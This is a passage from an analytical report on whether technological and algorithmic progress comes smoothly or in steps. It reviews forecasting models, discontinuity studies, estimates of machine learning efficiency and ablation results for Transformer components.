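γ is a measure of how hard it is to find cheap versions of a single component. If γ = 1, halving the cost takes 2^d times as many attempts in total, which is twice as many for independent components and 8 times as many when d = 3. Interdependence slows progress because a large saving requires all d new costs to be low at once. With d = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure in manufacturing.

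The same kind of trial and error can produce smooth or stepped progress, depending on how many components are tied as the slowest to improve. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven components, running each 50,000 times. In one design, four components were equally slow to improve. Together they came to dominate the total cost, which fell fairly steadily because it averaged over all four. In another design, a single component was much slower than the rest, and the total cost stayed flat for long stretches between occasional large drops, which became rarer over time.

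Maximum flow shows this interdependence, since the 2022 algorithm's many extra moves are worthwhile only with a data structure that makes each one fast. But the algorithm's total work is the number of moves multiplied by the work per move, whereas total work in the model is a sum. Improving either factor speeds up the whole algorithm by the same proportion, so neither becomes a bottleneck in the model's sense.

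The model also assumes that people search blindly and never redesign the connections between components, which its creators acknowledge are simplifications. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes it and earlier search models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. There is also no agreed way to divide an algorithm into components and count the links between them, so it is hard to use d to predict how fast a particular family of algorithms will improve.

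### When a proven bound stops progress

In all these models, another improvement is always possible, even if it is tiny or takes centuries. But once an algorithm's asymptotic complexity matches a proven lower bound, no further improvement on that measure is possible.

In the model of random draws, progress can stop with little warning. Suppose the draws have an exponential tail with an average step of one factor of ten, a bound lies six factors of ten above the starting point, and every idea that would have gone further lands exactly on the bound. About one idea in 400 (e^–6) then reaches the bound, after an average of six smaller records. The step that reaches it also averages about one factor of ten, so the sizes of the improvements don't indicate that progress is about to stop. For list search, binary search reached the bound on comparisons in one step.

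Researchers may then turn to something the bound doesn't cover, such as memory layouts or hashing for list search. Running time could therefore keep improving after complexity can no longer improve.

A bound that no algorithm has matched is much less informative, because it limits how much improvement is possible without showing that any idea in the pool can achieve any of that improvement. For maximum flow with arbitrary capacities, we can't use the models to determine whether the plateau at nm reflects an unproved limit or whether a faster algorithm remains to be found.

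## Can past data tell the patterns apart, and which forecasts better?

The record of a single algorithm family usually can't show whether its progress is ending gradually or in steps. A logistic curve's ceiling is almost impossible to estimate before the slowdown begins, and most families have had too few improvements to show whether the waits between them are getting longer. Forecasting tests on other technologies give mixed results. A step-and-wait model had the smallest errors on product performance over five years, though it only narrowly beat a forecast of no change. Forecasts that assume a constant exponential trend have done well on costs.

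### Early data don't fix the ceiling

Well before the midpoint t0 of a logistic curve, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it. Ignoring the 1 gives:

y(t) ≈ L exp(k(t - t0)) = [L exp(-k t0)] × exp(kt)

Data from this period determine k and the product in square brackets, but not L and t0 separately. If k is 0.2, the product stays the same when the ceiling doubles and the midpoint moves 3.5 years later, or when the ceiling is ten times as high and the midpoint moves 11.5 years later.

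The imaginary logistic family described earlier had L = 6, k = 0.2 and t0 = 20. A curve with L = 12, k = 0.182 and t0 = 25.2 stays within 4% of its performance in each of the first 15 years. By year 20, the first curve reaches 1,000 and the second about 2,300. By year 60, the first reaches a million and the second nearly a trillion. Even a curve with no ceiling, on which y itself grows exponentially forever, can fit the first ten years to within 2%. Real histories are much rougher than these curves, so differences of a few percent would be invisible.

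Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, estimates these errors from some 35,000 fits that he and Alain Debecker made to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20% with 90% confidence. The data cover half of the curve when they reach the midpoint, which is year 20 for the imaginary family. If y is the logarithm of performance, a 20% error either way puts L between 4.8 and 7.2, so final performance could be anywhere from 63,000 to 16 million times the starting level.

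The errors also tend to be underestimates. According to Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as it can, and noisy data make this bias worse. He compensates by trying several ways of weighting the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. The bias is especially serious for an algorithm family on a plateau, because a long flat stretch looks like a ceiling.

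Information from outside the performance record can help. If a proven lower bound supplies L, early data are enough to estimate k and t0. But this works only if some algorithm can reach the bound, and in 1998 nobody knew whether one could for maximum flow.

### Steps against smooth curves

In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied the histories of 14 technologies and found irregular steps rather than a single S-curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) then tested a step-and-wait model against eight other models. The data cover 804 technology-years across 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. Each history follows the best product on sale, judged by one attribute that matters to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. Any improvement, however small, counts as a step.

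The model draws the size of each step and the length of each wait from gamma distributions, which are flexible distributions for positive quantities. Each technology has its own typical step and wait, but the model assumes that these typical values vary around an average shared by all technologies. Without explanatory variables, the expected length of the next wait is:

expected wait = K × (a + sum of past waits) / (K × n + b)

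Here n is the number of past waits, and K, a and b are constants estimated from the other technologies. When a technology has few past waits, the forecast stays close to what is typical of the others, and it approaches the technology's own average as n grows.

Sood and his coauthors held back the last five years of each history and used each model to predict them. The alternatives included an exponential curve, which represents Moore's law, and three S-curves (logistic, Bass and Gompertz). Gupta and Tobit II are two other models with irregular steps. The table shows the median error in the logarithm of performance, first without and then with explanatory variables such as a technology's year of introduction and its number of competitors.

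| Model | Error without explanatory variables | Error with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-and-wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.55 |

The logarithms appear to be natural, because the paper uses natural logarithms for its growth rates. If so, an error of 0.20 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.22, compared with 1.27 for the forecast of no change and 1.57 for the exponential curve. The step-and-wait model was best or tied for best on 10 of the 25 technologies.

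Much of the model's success probably came from predicting no change. By its estimates, the median technology goes 4.5 years between steps, nearly as long as the test period. A forecast of no change is therefore hard to beat, and it had a smaller error than any of the smooth curves without explanatory variables. The model was exactly right about arc-discharge lamps but off by an average factor of about 4 for LEDs. Every competing forecast was also off by a factor of at least 3 for LEDs. The test therefore shows that the model predicts plateaus well, but not that it can predict large steps.

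The model can also describe nearly smooth progress, so the result doesn't show that technologies generally improve in large steps either. The estimated steps are about 1.4x every 15 months for magnetic memory, which would look like a curve on a long chart, and 3.6x every 11 years for optical memory.

Sood and colleagues found that technologies with more past steps had shorter rather than longer waits between steps, which gives little support to step-like exhaustion. They also reported that these technologies had smaller steps, but that effect was weak and not statistically significant. Part of the finding on waits may reflect differences between technologies, because a technology that improves often accumulates more steps. Technologies with long past waits tended to have larger steps, and those with more competitors tended to have smaller steps and longer waits.

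### Smooth rules for falling costs

Studies of costs have found that simple smooth rules forecast well. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies by hindcasting, or making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with later costs. Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, forecast best.

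A generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did almost as well as Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better. The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned the generalized Moore's law into a model that also predicts its own errors. If c(t) is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, the model is:

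c(t) = c(t - 1) + μ + noise

The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average yearly change, μ. Unlike deviations from a fixed trend line, each year's noise permanently shifts the path, so errors build up. The expected squared error, relative to the variance of the yearly noise, is:

(m - 1)/(m - 3) × (τ + τ^2/m)

In this formula, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ^2/m term comes from error in the estimated rate.

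For example, the cost of DRAM memory chips fell by about 36% a year, with yearly noise of 0.38 in the natural logarithm. Someone who used 30 yearly changes to forecast ten years ahead would expect a 90-fold fall, with a typical error of a factor of 4. With five yearly changes, the typical error would be a factor of 19. Farmer and Lafond found that unusually good years tend to follow each other, as do bad ones, which would make the actual errors somewhat larger.

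They tested the model on 53 technologies, making thousands of forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for this clustering, the errors grew much as the model predicted. They found little evidence of the extreme errors that rare, very large jumps would produce. Trends sometimes changed abruptly, but the changes were not frequent or large enough to make the forecasts useless.

Smooth rules can also underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a test on six energy technologies. In that test, costs fell faster than both experts and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws had predicted.

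#### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. A record of the best product on sale can't get worse, and it stays flat between launches. Unit cost averages over many materials, machines and factories, so it changes in most years. The asymptotic complexity of an algorithm family is more like the product record, while the running time of a large solver is more like unit cost.

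The studies also chose their technologies differently. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 but dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their improvement was not statistically significant. A technology on a long plateau could easily fail that test. Sood and colleagues kept incandescent lamps, for which their model gives an average wait of nearly 20 years. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will keep improving, so results for the remaining 53 may overstate how well a constant trend forecasts.

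The success of a random walk doesn't rule out steps, because the sum of many random jumps looks like a random walk. Farmer and Lafond found that the noise is larger in technologies that improve faster. Jumps could produce this pattern if they were about equally frequent in every technology but larger in some, though Farmer and Lafond suggest a trade-off between risk and return. Their data are evidence against jumps that are both very large and very rare.

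Nobody has compared these models on the same data. Farmer and Lafond didn't test a step-and-wait model. The closest comparison is in the 2012 study, where the exponential curve started from the last known performance but had the largest error of any model without explanatory variables.

### A search for large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for technologies that had suddenly moved far ahead of their past trend. It measures each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it put the technology ahead of trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. That gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump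 robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to stand out.

Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had a substantial jump and 15 had a large one. Only ten events caused a large, robust jump. They included nuclear weapons, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier materials.

These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends it thought were likely to contain jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound. Large robust jumps accounted for 16% of progress on a logarithmic scale, averaged over all the trends. This is close to the informal guess, mentioned earlier, that big jumps account for about 10% of progress in algorithms, but the two figures are based on different definitions of a big jump.

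One large jump did not make another more likely. If the 14 large robust jumps had been spread at random across the 38 trends, about 12 trends would have had at least one and about 2 would have had more than one. The actual numbers were 12 and 2. This is weak evidence, since the trends cover different lengths of time and some events caused jumps in more than one trend.

Substantial jumps occurred in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only 2 of the 6 that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Neither of the AI trends on the list, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in the ImageNet contest, had a substantial jump. However, the 2012 ImageNet winner could be compared with only two earlier years.

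The results also depend on which trend researchers extend. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for the trend's acceleration.

She also shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. The same can happen with algorithms that have to wait for faster computers.

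A step after a plateau isn't always a jump ahead of trend. The imaginary stepped family improved by 100x in each of years 5, 15 and 35. It had gained 4 factors of ten by year 15, and at that average rate it would have gained another 5.3 by year 35. The third jump added only 2, so it falls behind the trend and doesn't count as a discontinuity if the data contain only record-setting years. If the data contain every year, the same jump is about 16 years ahead of trend. The investigation is therefore better evidence about how often progress surprises people than about whether it comes in steps.

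### Forecasting a family with three jumps

If all we know about a family is that it has had three jumps in 60 years, how likely is it to go another 20 years without one?

If jumps arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, the answer depends on which rates seemed plausible beforehand. A common choice is a prior proportional to 1/rate, which treats a rate between one jump in 10 years and one in 100 as just as likely as a rate between one in 100 and one in 1,000. After n jumps in T years, the chance of none in the next s years is then:

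(T/(T + s))^n = (60/80)^3 ≈ 42%

A prior that treats all rates as equally likely would raise the exponent to 4 and lower the answer to 32%. Assuming the rate is exactly 3 per 60 years gives 37%.

If jumps instead follow the record process with constant effort, the chance is 60/80, or 75%, however many jumps there have been. This calculation doesn't need a prior for the rate, but it assumes that work on the problem began 60 years ago.

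| Assumption | Chance of no jump in 20 years | Median wait | Expected gain in 20 years if each jump is 100x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant unknown rate | 42% | 16 years | 2.0 factors of ten |
| Records, constant effort | 75% | 60 years | 0.6 factors of ten |
| Records, effort growing 5% a year | 36% | 14 years | 2.0 factors of ten |

If effort grows, the record process gives nearly the same forecast as a constant rate, so knowing how much people are working on a problem can matter as much as knowing which model is right. A logistic curve that had leveled off by year 60, as in the earlier example, would instead predict a gain of less than 1% over the next 20 years.

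None of the figures in the table depends on when the last jump happened. The constant-rate forecast uses only the number of jumps and the total time, so a family that jumped last year gets the same forecast as one that has been flat for 25 years. The published formula for the step-and-wait model has a different weakness, because it ignores the current wait. The stepped family's completed waits were 5, 10 and 20 years, which average 11.7. If we ignore the other technologies, the formula puts the next jump in about year 47, even though year 60 has already passed without one.

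All the forecasts in the table assume that another jump is possible. In the census of textbook algorithms, about 64% of families have already reached a proven limit on their complexity. For a family picked at random from that list and not checked against its limit, the chance of no jump would be 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.42, or 79%, with a constant rate, and 91% with the record process and constant effort. Checking for a matching lower bound would change the forecast more than choosing between the two models.

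### Too few jumps to choose a model

Three jumps give very little evidence about whether waits are getting longer, even in the stepped family, where each wait was twice as long as the one before. Given that there were three jumps in the 59 years after the first algorithm, a constant rate makes every set of three years equally likely. The record process, with its 1/t chance of a jump in year t, makes early dates more likely, but it makes the actual dates only about 1.3 times as likely as the constant rate does. Someone who began with no preference between the two models would now give the record process about a 56% chance.

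Other histories would be only slightly more informative. Over 60 years, the date of each jump multiplies the odds in favor of the correct model by about 1.6 to 1.9 on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take five or six jumps. The average family in the census has had 1.44 improvements, enough for odds of only about 2 to 1.

Pooling the census data across families can't settle which model is right, even though it gives a larger sample. The census's 163 improvements would be more than enough if every family followed the same process and received steady effort. But many families have reached their limits, and the census doesn't record how much work each one received.

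## Can measured trends in machine learning efficiency reveal a slowdown or a jump?

Measured trends can't yet reveal a slowdown or a jump in machine learning efficiency. The compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance probably falls severalfold each year, but estimates range from less than 2x to 60x a year, and the best-known ones assume a constant rate. Two studies have looked for a change in the rate. Both found signs of acceleration, but neither result is strong.

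### Fixing a level of performance

The most direct method is to pick a level of performance and track how much compute people need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown picked the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Their version's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. They counted the arithmetic operations that AlexNet and 15 later networks each needed to reach that accuracy.

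Training compute is proportional to the number of passes through the training images, multiplied by the operations per image in each pass. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations, or 69.3 billion operations per training image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or 1.56 billion. AlexNet therefore needed about 44 times as much compute, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The table lists the networks that set a record for efficiency.

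| Year | Network | Efficiency compared with AlexNet | Gain over the last record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 1x | – |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 4.3x | 4.3x |
| 2017 | MobileNet v1 | 11x | 2.6x |
| 2017 | ShuffleNet v1 | 21x | 1.9x |
| 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 25x | 1.2x |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 44x | 1.8x |

The history looks stepped, with a three-year plateau after 2014 and mostly shrinking jumps, but measurement choices had effects as large as the jumps. Hernandez and Brown adjusted how quickly the later networks' learning rate fell during training, which often raised the networks' measured efficiency by 2x to 4x. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have cut the total gain from 44x to 30x. The comparison also includes so few networks that adding one efficient design from 2015 or 2016 could remove the plateau.

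The chosen level of performance matters too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the rate at several levels of accuracy, this time counting only the network's first guess. At 60% accuracy, the compute requirement halved every 7.7 months, which is about 3x a year. At 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000x a year. The second figure is so high because early methods might need almost unlimited compute to get that accurate. If researchers keep moving to harder targets, progress can therefore seem to accelerate when only the target has changed. (Hernandez and Brown did find nearly the same rate at a second, higher level, with a doubling time of 17 months.)

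### Fitting a model to many systems

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a level by fitting an equation to many image-recognition systems at once. In their model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and each of these combines a quantity with a date. For compute, the fitted equation is:

effective compute = constant + 0.159 × (year – 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

One year of better methods adds 0.159. To get the same increase from compute alone, ln(compute) must rise by 0.159 / 0.154 = 1.03, which takes 2.8 times as much compute. These values imply that efficiency doubles every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to resampled data to allow for uncertainty, and they report a doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months.

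*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies a similar method to systems that predict the next word in a text. Its preferred model is:

prediction error = (A / N^α) × e^(–a(Y – Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(–b(Y – Y0))

N is the number of adjustable values in the system, D is the amount of training text, Y is the date and Y0 is a reference date. The other letters are constants the researchers estimate from the data. According to the fit, compute requirements halve every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

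The study's best-known estimate is that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000x more compute. The researchers calculated this by extending an estimated rate over the whole period, and they point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x. The total is also very sensitive to the rate. A doubling time of exactly 8.4 months would give only about 7,400x over nine years.

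### Recent estimates

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because systems soon reach the top score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. It first estimates how much the score rises with compute within a family of models trained with the same methods, then attributes the rest of the best models' progress to better methods.

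On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each increase of 1 in ln(compute), and better methods added 0.297 to it each year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x. But the 0.168 figure comes from only three families of four models each. Two families imply gains of 4x and 5x a year, and the third implies 20x. The range of 1x to 50x also includes the statistical uncertainty within each family.

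*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a higher estimate. It measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what earlier models could do. A line through the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 implies that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

A 2026 review in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI covers most of these studies, and its author worked on some of them. He guesses the rate is around 10x a year when all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but says this guess might change from day to day.

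| Source | Systems | Gain per year | Stated range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5x | 1.4x to 10x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models up to 2025 | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | – | 16x to 60x |
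| Epoch AI review | Current language models | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The apparent speedup from the top of the table to the bottom is poor evidence that progress accelerated, because the studies cover different tasks and use different methods. The choice of method alone can produce a similar spread. Using the same collection of models, the benchmark-linking study produced central estimates from 2.7x to 20x a year by changing how it separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. The Epoch AI review still suggests that progress may have sped up in recent years.

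*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree on about 3x or 4x a year: the eight-month halving time for language models, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a calculation from the falling prices of open models. But an average rate can hide plateaus, as it does in the census of textbook algorithms.

### Why a rate says little about the shape

The fitted models for images and language include the date only in a term that grows exponentially at a constant rate. The fitted trend is therefore always a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even if actual progress plateaued, jumped or gradually slowed.

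Suppose efficiency improves by 3x every year for eight years, for a total of 6,561x. The same total could come from just two improvements of 81x, one at the end of year 2 and one at the end of year 6. With evenly spaced data, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency has a slope equivalent to 3x a year in the steady case and 3.4x in the stepped case. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any published estimate, so the slope can't distinguish the two cases.

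Erdil and Besiroglu knew their model had this limitation. They would have preferred to estimate efficiency separately for each year, but they had too few systems, most of them recent. They warn readers not to conclude from their results that the pace of innovation was constant.

The same assumption means that another apparent slowdown is not evidence of slower innovation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 41% of the improvement between a 2012 system and a 2016 one to better methods, but only 7% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer (the design behind most current language models) and GPT-3. The paper's model assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, so their share fell because developers increased the size of their models and training data much faster.

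Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance doesn't assume a constant rate of progress, but there are usually too few models to show the shape of the trend clearly. The benchmark-linking study tried this for ten narrow ranges of its capability score. The estimated reduction in compute was 300x a year for the 7 models scoring between 1.3 and 1.6, but only 10x a year for the 12 models scoring between 1.4 and 1.7, even though the two ranges overlap heavily. A real jump would be hard to recognize in data this noisy.

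Benchmark scores can also level off while systems are still improving, because the best systems are already close to the top score. Errors in a benchmark's answers make this happen sooner. Developers can make progress look faster than it is by training specifically for a benchmark, which raises scores without an equal improvement on other tasks.

Post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run, is another gap in the measurements. It includes teaching a model to work through problems at length before answering. The language-model study excludes post-training, and the later studies capture it only partly because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. The Epoch AI review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10x in efficiency on some benchmarks, a jump that would not appear in a record of the main training run alone.

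The reverse can happen with distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used about 3% of the compute. Studies normally count only the compute used to train the small model, so the result looks like a large gain in efficiency even though someone had to train the larger model first.

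### Differences between laboratories

The fitted models also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimated rate of progress, because the data don't fully capture the quality of a developer's methods, and the uncaptured part may be related to how much compute the developer uses.

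Suppose ten times as much compute raises a model's score by 10 points, and better methods add 5 points a year. Methods then improve efficiency by a factor of 3.2 (the square root of ten) each year. The field has two laboratories, A and B, which also increase their compute by a factor of 3.2 each year, adding another 5 points. A always has ten times as much compute as B.

If A also has better methods that add 5 points, its models score 15 points higher than B's in any given year. An analyst who assumes equal methods will conclude that ten times as much compute adds 15 points instead of 10. The analyst will then credit compute with 7.5 of the 10 points that each laboratory gains per year, and methods with only 2.5. The estimated efficiency gain is then 10^(2.5 / 15), or 1.5x a year.

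If A's methods are instead 5 points worse than B's, the gap is only 5 points. The analyst then credits 2.5 points a year to compute and 7.5 to methods, and estimates a gain of 10^(7.5 / 5), or 32x a year, although the true rate is 3.2x in both cases.

According to the Epoch AI review, Whitfill's argument implies that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the language-model study's estimate. At that rate, compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every eight months. The review's author, who worked on that study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The benchmark-linking study reduces the problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models, but it relies on only those three families.

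This bias could also make the pace of improvement seem to change. In the example, the estimate would rise from 1.5x to 32x if the laboratory with less compute took the lead in methods, even if the field kept improving at the same rate.

Differences between developers are especially misleading over short periods, which an analyst has to examine to find a jump. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. The two models came from different companies, so the gap may only show that one company already had better methods. Treating it as a month of progress would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

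### Tests for a change of pace

*Algorithmic progress in language models* tests whether the rate of progress changed at a single point. The researchers let the rate differ before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, testing one year at a time. Progress was faster after each date, but the difference was large only for 2017. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and that they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

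This result is weak evidence against a slowdown after the transformer appeared in 2017, because the rate did not clearly fall when the researchers split the data at 2018. It can't show whether progress came in steps. The test looks for a lasting change in the rate, so it could miss a plateau followed by a jump. (The researchers separately estimated a one-time gain from the transformer, but they didn't search for jumps at unknown dates.)

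The benchmark-linking study instead estimated the date of the change from the data. Its capability score for the best models rose by 0.35 a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 a year after that, an acceleration of 1.95x. This was just short of the 2x threshold the researchers had set for a detection. They also note that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete seems to have started growing faster in 2024.

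In tests on artificial data with realistic noise, one method for detecting accelerations usually caught a doubling of the rate of improvement within two or three months. However, it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none. If one data series in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

Even if the April 2024 break is real, it might not be a break in efficiency, because capability also rises when developers use more compute. If compute kept growing at the same rate, and the average effect of compute given earlier is right, the yearly efficiency gain must have become about 7 times as large. Faster growth in compute could instead explain some or all of the change. The researchers suggest that the spread of reasoning models likely caused the faster progress after September 2024. If so, that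 progress came partly from post-training.

None of these studies tests for a ceiling on efficiency. The language-model researchers couldn't estimate even the limit on performance (the minimum error that no amount of compute or data can remove) well enough to include it in their main model. That limit should be easier to estimate than a ceiling on efficiency, because scaling experiments provide direct evidence about it.

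### What a better test would need

A test for a slowdown or jump would first require more models per year. Suppose efficiency normally improves by 3x a year, and models from the same year typically differ from their average by a factor of 3. A year without progress would leave the average 3x below the trend. A researcher comparing two yearly averages would need about 8 independent models from each year to detect that shortfall at two standard errors. If models typically differ from their average by a factor of 10, the researcher would need about 35 from each year. The language-model study has over 200 models, but few are from before 2017, and up to three come from any one paper.

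Experiments would avoid several of these problems. Researchers could take the methods in use each year, train new models with them on the same data and hardware, and measure them all on a test that none can saturate. They would know the compute exactly, and differences between laboratories would matter much less. They would have to repeat the experiment at several scales, because some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. To cover post-training, they would have to count the compute it uses and the compute of any larger model used for distillation.

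The analysis would then have to compare how well a constant rate, a gradual slowdown and a series of jumps each predict later results that weren't used to fit them. A drop in the average rate isn't enough to tell a gradual slowdown from a series of jumps. Hernandez and Brown suggest that gains of only 2x every five years would be a clear sign that progress had slowed, compared with about 15x every five years in their data. But a 2x gain over five years could come from one jump followed by four flat years or from small improvements throughout.

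## How much machine learning progress came from a few large changes?

The switch to the Transformer design and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text may account for most of the training efficiency that language models gained between 2012 and 2023. This estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, which extrapolates from small experiments far beyond the range they covered. Studies that score models on benchmarks attribute much of the progress to better training data instead. In a public competition to train one small model as fast as possible, nearly all the progress has come from dozens of modest improvements.

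### Replacing one component at a time

The 22,000x estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* came from the published results of whole systems, so it couldn't show where most of the gain came from. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments to find the sources. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters (adjustable values), replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

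| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
| --- | --- |
| Normalizing values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.17x |
| Simpler normalization formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05x |

No component reduces the compute needed by as much as 2x, and multiplying all the gains gives only about 6x, which is too high because the gains overlap. When the researchers reverted four parts of the design at once, the model needed 1.33x as much compute, compared with the 3.55x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They also compared the modern Transformer with the kind of network that preceded it. At this small scale, they measured a gain of 7.9x, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7x.

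Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Adding up separately measured improvements will therefore overstate what many small changes contributed. The amount of overlap is uncertain, however. Curves fitted to many training runs give the 1.33x figure, but a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7x.

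Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other papers: about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3x for better datasets, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 of the 22,000x unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

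The missing gain could come from scale-dependent innovations, changes in training method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them by training Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the standard design for language tasks before the Transformer appeared in 2017. It processes text one word or word fragment at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier text, whereas a Transformer can use earlier words directly.

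The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. For each design, the researchers fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

prediction error = 1.9 + A × C^(-α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the Transformer's removable error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. Putting the four older parts back lowered the Transformer's exponent only slightly, to 0.089.

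The gap widens with scale because the slopes differ. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute to reach an error of 5.3, and 29x as much to reach 4.4. Extending the lines gives a gap of about 77x at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 recipe by Kaplan and colleagues puts most extra compute into model size. With 100 times as much compute, developers following it would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe increases both about equally, by around 10 times each. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, switching to the 2022 recipe reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 (their figure for 2023 training budgets) and about 18 at 10^24. These figures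 apply only if developers had been following the 2020 recipe, which is unclear for many models.

The table shows how the gains combine at the 2023 scale. The total differs slightly from the product because of rounding.

| Change | Gain | Factors of ten | Share of the logarithmic total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
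| Mixture of experts and the tested components | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total, 2012–2023 | 3,360x | 3.53 | 100% |

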